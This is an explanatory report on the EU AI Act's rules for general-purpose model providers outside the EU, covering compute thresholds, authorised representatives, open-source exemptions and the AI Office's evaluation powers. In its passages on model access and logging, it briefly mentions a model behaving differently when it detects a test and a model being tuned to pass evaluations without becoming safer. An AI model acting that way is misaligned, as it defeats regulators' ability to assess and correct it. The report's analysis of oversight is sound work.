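# EU AI Office powers over general-purpose AI providers based outside the EU, and how far they can be enforced

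## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. The Act places stricter duties on riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and a longer list of "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, credit and education.

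A shorter part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many of those products run. Its rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents and model access from developers, order changes and fine them. It is much less clear how far it can enforce these powers against a company whose staff and servers are in California or Hangzhou.

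The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the 2024 AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, a few days before the Commission's new powers began. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, the most significant change for most businesses was a delay to the high-risk rules. The duties and dates for general-purpose models barely changed.

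### Which models count

Article 3 of the AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies can also build such a model into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot is an AI system, which is legally distinct from the model that produces its answers. The two have separate duties and sometimes separate regulators.

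Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives the threshold as 10²³ operations, for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. The threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may be too narrow to fall under the rules and a model below it may be general enough to do so. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

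The Act itself sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended text word for word from the EU's legal database. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

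A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In that notice, the developer may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. The duties still apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties continue. If it accepts, they end when the developer hears of the decision.

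All this assumes that the developer reports its compute, which outsiders can usually only estimate. Even if the developer does not report it, the Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk under Article 51, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. To do so, it needs evidence that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also adjust the compute threshold as the technology changes.

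### Who has to comply, and with what

The duties fall on the provider. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business. A company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, often one made by someone else, is a downstream provider.

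Many downstream providers adjust the models they use, for example by training them further on their own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the adjustment takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10²⁴, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. This rule saves European businesses much paperwork, but when they build on a foreign model, the duties for that model nearly always stay with the foreign developer, and the Commission has to get its information from that developer.

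Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Some of the Article 53 duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
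|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Testing of the model, including adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
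| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's design, training, testing and data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. The copyright policy must include a way to detect when rights holders have opted out of data mining and to respect that choice. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, so that the developer finds its weaknesses before others do.

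Outsiders can check little of a provider's compliance. They can see whether it has published a summary of its training content, but the technical documentation stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it. They also have few ways of telling whether a risk assessment was done carefully, poorly or at all. Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary, so much of the regime depends on providers answering the Commission's requests.

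### The AI Office and the other bodies

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff do the technical and investigative work, but the Commission itself makes formal decisions, such as fines. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade relations with the United States and China.

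Under Article 88, the Commission has exclusive competence to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so no national regulator can open its own case against a provider under them. Enforcement of the rest of the Act is mostly national. Each of the 27 member states must name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. The states had until August 2025 to appoint these authorities and name a single point of contact, but Marcelin reports that the Commission's list of contact points had only eight entries in March 2026. Enforcement of the general-purpose model rules does not depend on these national authorities. By contrast, national authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires them to work together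 on cross-border cases.

The July 2026 amendment also moved supervision of some AI systems to the Commission. With certain exceptions, the AI Office now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission already oversees under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A foreign developer that runs a chatbot on its own model will usually face one EU regulator for both the chatbot and the model. In the same amendment, the legislators told the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff, which suggests that they did not assume it would otherwise have them.

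The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates but cannot investigate or fine anyone. The scientific panel, which consists of 60 independent experts selected by the Commission, also advises. Its one formal power is to issue a "qualified alert", which can prompt the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk.

### When the rules began to apply

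Article 113 of the Act sets the timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended. The chapter with the duties for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine the models' providers, took effect on 2 August 2026, together with the Commission's other enforcement powers. The Commission therefore had no means of compelling providers to meet their duties for the first twelve months.

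Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The effect of this extension is limited because developers replace their leading models quickly, and newer models do not get it. However, the Commission cannot yet insist on full documentation for some older models still in use.

The July 2026 amendment changed none of these dates. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. News of "delays to the AI Act" usually refers to these postponements.

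### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. A provider with a model above 10²⁵ operations must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Act does not specify which tests are enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

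Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, but its legal weight is modest. A provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas following the code creates no such presumption, as the legislators repeated in the July 2026 amendment. Signatories mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator.

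In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Canada's Cohere and Europe's Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted some 26 companies when the Commission first published names in August 2025. The number can change because companies may sign late or withdraw at any time.

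xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The trade publication TechInformed reported that the company called the rest of the code "overreach". It still owes the transparency and copyright duties, and has to show by other means that it meets them. Meta signed nothing. It announced its refusal before the first list came out, on the grounds that the code restricts innovation. No major Chinese developer was on the first list, and none was on the list of September 2026.

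A second code with a similar name covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and signing it has no bearing on the duties in Articles 53 and 55. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026. Meta is among them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site about the EU's "conditional need" for Chinese models. The Chinese model developers stayed out of this code too, and the only Chinese signatory the article names is the computer maker Lenovo.

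Under the Act, companies that do not sign the Code of Practice must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code, they will have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them point by point with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they are doing. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. For the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

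The prospect of extra questions is a fair reason to sign the code for a company that wants good relations with Brussels, but a weaker one for a company that does not intend to answer them. The Commission's preferred method also depends on cooperation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. According to the notice, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are already working on it. Talks may achieve a lot with these signatories, but they will not settle much with a developer that has signed nothing, has no office in the EU and sees little to gain from taking part.

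## Which foreign developers are covered and the duty to appoint a representative

A developer with no office in the EU can owe every duty in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 2, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether" they are established in the EU or outside it. A laboratory in Hangzhou and a start-up in Paris that offer the same model to European customers therefore have nearly the same duties. The main difference is that the laboratory may also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

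Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI systems that are not offered in the EU, as long as someone uses the systems' output there. No such rule exists for models. If a US company offers its model only to US customers, and one of them emails a report written with it to Berlin, the model rules do not apply to the company. Article 2 excludes research, development and testing before release, including for models.

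### What counts as placing a model on the market

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market. They include first offering the model in the EU through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model), a cloud service, a software library or a public download site. Supplying a physical copy, installing the model on a customer's own machines, and building it into a web chatbot or mobile app also count.

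Under the ninth example, a model that a company never releases still counts if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A foreign developer could therefore come under the rules if it keeps its best model in-house but uses it to run a service for European customers.

Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's commentary, found the examples useful but not sufficient, because each case still needs its own assessment. One such case is a model offered for public download. EU product law generally treats an online offer as part of the EU market if it targets users in the EU. A web shop's languages, currencies and delivery areas show which users it targets, but a page of model weights usually has no prices or delivery areas and is open to the whole world. The Commission will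 probably treat any upload that Europeans can freely download as a release on the EU market, but a developer that had done nothing to attract European users could contest this in court.

The provider in such a case is the developer, not the company that runs the download site. The developer also remains the provider when a European business builds the model into a product. For example, Huxiu reports that Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into its product lifecycle management software. Under the guidelines, Siemens would be responsible for its software as an AI system, and Alibaba for the model inside it.

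### Developers that exclude the EU

A model can also reach the EU without its developer's involvement. Suppose a Chinese developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. According to the European Commission, the model is on the EU market as soon as the app is, and the Chinese developer is its provider. Dealing only with customers outside the EU therefore does not exempt a developer from the rules.

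The developer can avoid these duties by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use inside AI systems meant for the EU. If the company in Singapore goes ahead anyway, it becomes the provider of the model and takes on the developer's duties. The guidelines contain no sample wording for the exclusion, but some developers already include one in their licences. For instance, the licence that the Chinese company Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 applies worldwide except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

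The rule gives the AI Office a company to hold responsible, often one with more business in Europe than the developer has. But that company may be unable to comply, because it would have to document the training of a model it did not train and publish a summary of data it has never seen. The guidelines let a company that substantially modifies a model document only its own changes, but this relief does not cover a company that becomes the provider because of an exclusion. The safest course for such a company is to choose another model. If it is based outside the EU, it may also need its own representative.

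### How Article 54 works

Since 2 August 2025, Article 54 has required providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative can be a person or a company, but must be established in the EU. The provider must also enable the representative to do the job, which in practice means giving it documents and access to people who can answer questions.

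The mandate has to empower the representative to carry out four tasks:

- to verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55;
- to keep a copy of the documentation, and the provider's contact details, available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market;
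- to give the AI Office, when it makes a reasoned request, all the information needed to show compliance;
- to cooperate with the authorities in any action they take on the model, including when it is part of someone else's AI system.

The first task is the most demanding. Friedl, in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that checking the provider's compliance can require access to a wide range of internal documents. For a model with systemic risk, the representative would have to judge whether the developer has tested the model properly and assessed its risks. Few outside firms could do that well for a leading laboratory. The representative verifies compliance, but the provider remains responsible for it. The summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a popular online guide to the Act, overstates the representative's duty when it says the representative is responsible for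 ensuring that the model meets EU rules.

The second task may help the AI Office most, because it gives the Office access to a copy of the documentation in the EU. If the provider stops answering letters, the Office can ask the representative for that copy. The documentation will not contain the model itself, so a representative can rarely help with a model evaluation that the provider refuses.

The mandate must also allow the authorities to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on all compliance matters. The AI Office can therefore send its questions to the representative in the EU rather than to the provider abroad. On request, the representative must give the Office a copy of the mandate in an official EU language.

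Finally, the representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. The Office may therefore be warned by someone who has seen the provider's documents, but it may also lose its local contact just as a dispute begins. Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a successor and no rule for what happens to the ten-year file in the meantime. A provider that wants to stay on the EU market would presumably have to find a new representative at once, and careful candidates would ask why the previous one left before accepting.

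### Whether an Irish subsidiary is enough

Many large US developers have a subsidiary in Ireland or elsewhere in the EU. If the subsidiary made the parent company "established" in the EU, the parent might not need a representative. The Act does not define "established", and its wording varies. Article 54 applies to providers "established in third countries", while Article 2 refers to representatives of providers "not established in the Union". A US corporation with a branch in Dublin could be established in both places, and would then need a representative under Article 54's wording but not under Article 2's. The European Commission's guidelines use a broader phrase, "established or located within a third country", which suggests that such a corporation would need a representative.

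If a US parent company is the provider, having an Irish subsidiary does not seem to make the parent established in the EU under the AI Act, though only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Act attaches the duties to a particular provider, and the subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent. The company's best counterargument comes from the GDPR, which treats any stable arrangement through which a company carries on real activity as an establishment, whether it is a branch or a subsidiary. On that approach, a US developer with staff in Dublin has an establishment in the EU. However, the AI Act took its rules on representatives largely from product-safety law.

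A company can easily avoid the problem by appointing its own subsidiary in a short written mandate, which nothing in Article 54 prevents. Alternatively, the subsidiary could be the provider. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that has someone else develop a model and then places it on the market is the provider. A US group could try to arrange its European releases that way, although the Commission would look at who really released the model and under whose name.

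A subsidiary is a convenient representative because its staff can reach the provider's engineers and documents, but it is unlikely to report its parent to the AI Office. An outside firm is freer to report the provider, though it depends on the provider for its fees and information.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have appointed a representative or who it is. Some US developers have well-known EU companies. For example, OpenAI Ireland and Anthropic Ireland are the contracting parties for consumers in the European Economic Area, but this does not show that they hold a mandate under Article 54. The Article does not require providers to publish the representative's name or register it with the AI Office, which sees the mandate only if it asks. The best place to look may be the public summaries of training content, because the draft template that the EU AI Office (2025) presented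 for them that January included a field for the authorised representative.

Some providers have appointed outside firms as their representatives. One such firm is Prighter, which represents developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a partner there, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's first requests, in August 2026, show that it expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Mätzler has a commercial interest in the duty but also sees the Office's letters, and names no clients. There is even less public evidence on Chinese developers. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so their absence from its list of signatories doesn't show whether they have appointed a representative, which Article 54 requires.

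### Whether the representative is liable for the provider

Article 54 does not let the AI Office fine a representative for the provider's breaches, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only the providers of general-purpose models. If the AI Office could fine representatives, it would have someone within reach of European courts even when the provider had no assets in the EU.

Friedl disagrees and argues that representatives can face fines under Article 99. However, the relevant part of Article 99 names representatives appointed under Article 22, who act for providers of high-risk AI systems, but not those appointed under Article 54. Article 99 also contains a general requirement that member states set penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that includes all authorised representatives. A national authority might try to use that requirement against a model provider's representative,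 but Article 88 gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the chapter that contains Article 54.

The representative has duties of its own, such as keeping the file and answering the AI Office. Under Articles 91 and 92, the provider "or its representative" must supply what the Commission requests. Yet the Act provides no clear fine for a representative that loses the file or ignores the request. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on opening proceedings, interim measures and the right to reply also concern the provider rather than the representative.

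Two older EU laws show that the legislators could have chosen otherwise. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online services with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative. Article 13 allows authorities to hold the representative liable for breaches of the Act, in addition to any action against the company. The company must also give the representative enough powers and resources to cooperate with the authorities.

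The GDPR is less clear. Article 27 requires many foreign companies that process Europeans' data to appoint a representative, and preserves the right to take legal action against the companies themselves. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble adds that the representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company breaks the rules. Some lawyers took this to mean the representative was liable in the company's place.

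The English High Court rejected that reading in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* in 2021. The claimant objected to a profile in a database that World Compliance, a US company, sold to businesses for screening customers. The claim was brought against the company's UK representative, and the court struck it out. The judge found that the articles of the GDPR gave the representative a real but limited role as a local point of contact, and that a recital could not add liability that the articles did not contain. The judge also reasoned that legislators would have said so more plainly if they had wanted representatives to answer for foreign companies' breaches. The EU's data protection authorities had reached much the same conclusion in joint guidelines in 2019.

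| | AI Act, Article 54 | Digital Services Act, Article 13 | GDPR, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the representative must be | Anywhere in the EU | A member state where the company offers its services | A member state where the people concerned are |
| Publication of the representative's name | Not required by the Article | Required | Required in privacy notices |
| Liability for the company's breaches | No provision | Expressly possible | Suggested in a recital, rejected in *Rondon* |
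| Duty to resign if the company breaks the law | Yes | No | No |

An English judgment on the GDPR does not bind the Court of Justice, but its reasoning applies with more force to the AI Act. The GDPR had a recital that supported the claimant, while Article 54 has no comparable support. The legislators also wrote Article 54 after the Digital Services Act had imposed liability on representatives in a single sentence. In Article 99, they named the representatives of high-risk providers but not those of model providers. The AI Office can therefore use an Article 54 representative to deliver a request to the provider or obtain a file, but probably not to collect a fine.

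### When open-source developers are exempt

Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk. This exemption matters a great deal for Chinese laboratories, many of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions set out in the European Commission's guidelines, and publishing the weights is not enough to satisfy them.

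The licence must allow everyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on similar terms, and it may contain proportionate safety restrictions. A licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. A licence that excludes the EU would not qualify either. A developer whose attempt to exclude the EU is too vague could therefore be covered as a provider without qualifying for the exemption.

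To keep the exemption, the developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It may not charge commercial users while giving academics the model free, or offer the model only on its own paid website. It may not collect users' personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for the model's security. But it can sell optional extras. A laboratory that publishes its weights freely and also sells access through its own API keeps the exemption, because users can run the model without paying the laboratory.

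Under the third condition, the developer must publish details of the model's architecture and use as well as its weights. These details include the types of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into other systems.

The exemption applies to each model separately, so a developer with one exempt model still needs a representative for another that it offers only through a paid API.

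### An example: a Chinese laboratory with no EU office

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou, with no staff or subsidiary in the EU, trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, so the total is:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The model's training compute is well above the indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations for a general-purpose model and below the 10²⁵ at which the law presumes systemic risk. The laboratory uploads the weights to a public download site under a standard open-source licence and also sells access through an API. The release is free but part of the laboratory's business, so it counts as placing the model on the EU market.

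The laboratory is the provider, so it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If it meets the three conditions, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or appoint a representative. A European company that builds the model into a product must follow the rules for AI systems, but does not take over the laboratory's duties.

If the laboratory publishes no summary of its training data, it breaks the Act. The AI Office can write to it in Hangzhou, but there is no representative in the EU to receive the letter and no technical documentation to request. The law is based on the assumption that openness makes up for this, which is partly true because anyone can download and test the model. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright and summary duties still apply to open models.

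A year later, the laboratory trains a successor with 80 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (80 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is now above the threshold and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks. Before it uploads the weights, it must sign a mandate with a representative in the EU and supply the technical documentation. It also takes on the duties under Article 55, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting.

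The Act sets no limit on the number of parameters, although Huxiu puts the line for leading Chinese models at 70 billion. By the same rough formula, a model of that size would pass 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. A laboratory that relied on the parameter count could appoint a representative it did not need, or fail to appoint one for a smaller model trained on more data.

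The Commission can also designate the first model as one with systemic risk, despite its lower compute. It interprets the extra duties as starting when the provider hears of the decision. The laboratory would then need a representative for a model already on the market, although Article 54 requires the appointment before the model is placed there. It would presumably have to appoint one without delay. If the Commission accepted that the second model posed no systemic risk, the exemption would apply again.

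If the laboratory releases the second model without appointing a representative, it breaches Article 54 from the first day. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the laboratory comply and, where necessary and appropriate, that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine the laboratory for the original breach and for ignoring a request. A fine for failing to appoint a representative would have a precedent in privacy law, where the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com for the same failure.

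In urgent cases, the European Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage as well as an apparent breach. Failing to appoint a representative would not normally be enough by itself, though it could add to the case against a dangerous model.

All these measures apply to the laboratory, not to the companies that distribute its model. For high-risk AI systems, an EU importer must also make sure that the foreign provider has appointed a representative, and can be fined for failing to check. The Act defines importers only for AI systems, so no one has that duty for a model. A download site can host the weights and a European business can run them without asking whether the laboratory has a representative. The business does not become the provider either, because the laboratory's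 failure to appoint a representative does not count as clearly excluding the EU. The duty to appoint one therefore works best with companies that already intend to deal with the AI Office. If the laboratory ignores it, the Commission still has to pursue a company in Hangzhou that has no representative in the EU, and it has no file to consult.

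## What the law lets the AI Office demand: documents, model access and corrective measures

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers. These powers apply whether or not a provider has appointed a representative. A case can start with the AI Office's own monitoring, an alert from the scientific panel or a complaint from a downstream provider. A national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs help with its own work.

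*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: requesting documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures. The Act makes only part of this order compulsory. The Commission must ask for information before it evaluates a model to check compliance, but it can start with an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk. All three powers depend on the provider to act, because the Commission cannot log in to a foreign company's servers or switch off its model.

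### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not set the length of the deadline. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

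The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a company a request for information the panel needs for its own work, but it cannot question the company directly. The AI Office assesses whether to send the request under the panel's procedural rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

The first requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The title is odd because "simple request" has a settled meaning in EU competition law. A company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission has to ask by formal decision. The Digital Services Act has the same two kinds of request. So does the July 2026 amendment for AI systems, which requires the AI Office to tell the recipient of a simple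 request that it is not obliged to reply.

Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the provider or its representative "shall supply" the information. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which gives the rules on fines, lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request separately from false or incomplete answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider for refusal alone. The maximum is the general one of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, not the 1% that Christoph gives.

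A provider that ignored one of the August letters would probably argue that the title indicated that answering was voluntary. It could add that Article 91 requires a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for failing to answer. The second argument is weak, because Article 91's warning matches the one the amendment requires when the AI Office compels an answer about an AI system by decision. Both cover incomplete answers, while the warning in a simple request about a system covers only incorrect or misleading ones.

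The letter's title alone should not change what the Act requires, so the Commission can probably fine a provider that does not reply. The provider would have a stronger case if the letter said replying was optional, because EU courts protect expectations that an authority has created. The Commission could remove the doubt by sending a second request, in the form of a decision, before fining a provider for not replying.

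The Commission can ask only for information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, so it cannot request a developer's whole email archive unless the assessment requires it. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions but need not admit that it broke the law. The same protection would presumably apply under the Act.

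### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

*Article 92* of the Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. It can evaluate any such model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is one with systemic risk. In that case, it does not have to request information first.

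The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office may then investigate the model for systemic risk, though it can also do so without an alert. In either case it must consult the European AI Board before the evaluation, but the Board has no veto.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may choose to open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Article 101 provides no separate fine for a provider that declines to take part, though the provider still has a general duty to cooperate. The dialogue lets the provider explain its safeguards before outsiders test them and helps the AI Office work out what access to request.

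The AI Office can run some tests without the provider's permission. Its staff can subscribe to a commercial model, or download an open-weight one, and test it as any customer would. The Office needs Article 92 to examine what customers cannot see.

### The access that the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation spells out what this can include. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Under Article 2, the European Commission may demand:

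- access through an API, to send the model inputs and receive its outputs;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

The last item would let an evaluator inspect the model's internal workings while it produces an answer, and alter them to see how the answer changes. Access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not set that as the upper limit. If the provider's staff can use a version without safety filters, the Commission can ask for that version too.

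Developers had advance notice of these powers. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft rules already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

The Commission must request access by a formal decision that specifies the technical means, components and conditions of access, and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. An evaluation may need many thousands of answers from the model, and without such standards a provider could technically comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede a proper evaluation.

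The access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A provider could reasonably object to handing over its weights if the Commission only wanted to know whether its chatbot answers questions about explosives. The Commission could more easily defend a request for weights if it wanted to know how hard it is to remove the safeguards, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

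The regulation does not say where the evaluators must work. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on a computer in Brussels or a supervised session on the developer's own servers in California, and the Commission would have to specify which in its decision. Most developers would strongly prefer the supervised session, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the whole model. A supervised session also leaves the developer in control of the machines and able to end the session.

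### Turning off the provider's logs

Companies that run AI models usually record who uses the models and what those users ask. During an evaluation, the provider would be able to see from these logs which dangers the Commission was testing for and how. The provider could then prepare its answers to the expected findings, or train the model to do well on those tests without making it safer in general.

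The implementing regulation lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Providers can reasonably object that they also use logs to notice when someone is copying their weights, and that evaluators with deep access are an attractive target for hackers. A sensible decision might leave security logs running but withhold them from the staff who train the model. The regulation would permit this, because it allows logging to be turned off only as far as necessary.

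The Commission would also struggle to check whether the provider had complied. An API looks the same from outside whether or not the provider is recording the questions. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could look for logs, but they would still depend on the provider to show them all the relevant machines.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or use the EU's procurement rules. The Commission will probably need outside help. Christoph describes the AI Office's systemic-risk unit as small and the pool of qualified evaluators as even smaller.

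Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires the Commission, when judging an expert's independence, to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. An automatic ban, though simpler, could have ruled out many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models, who often gained it by working for the developers.

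Each expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can submit reasoned objections, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime.

Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The Commission must assess their security protocols before appointing them and can end the appointment if these lapse. Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to the experts.

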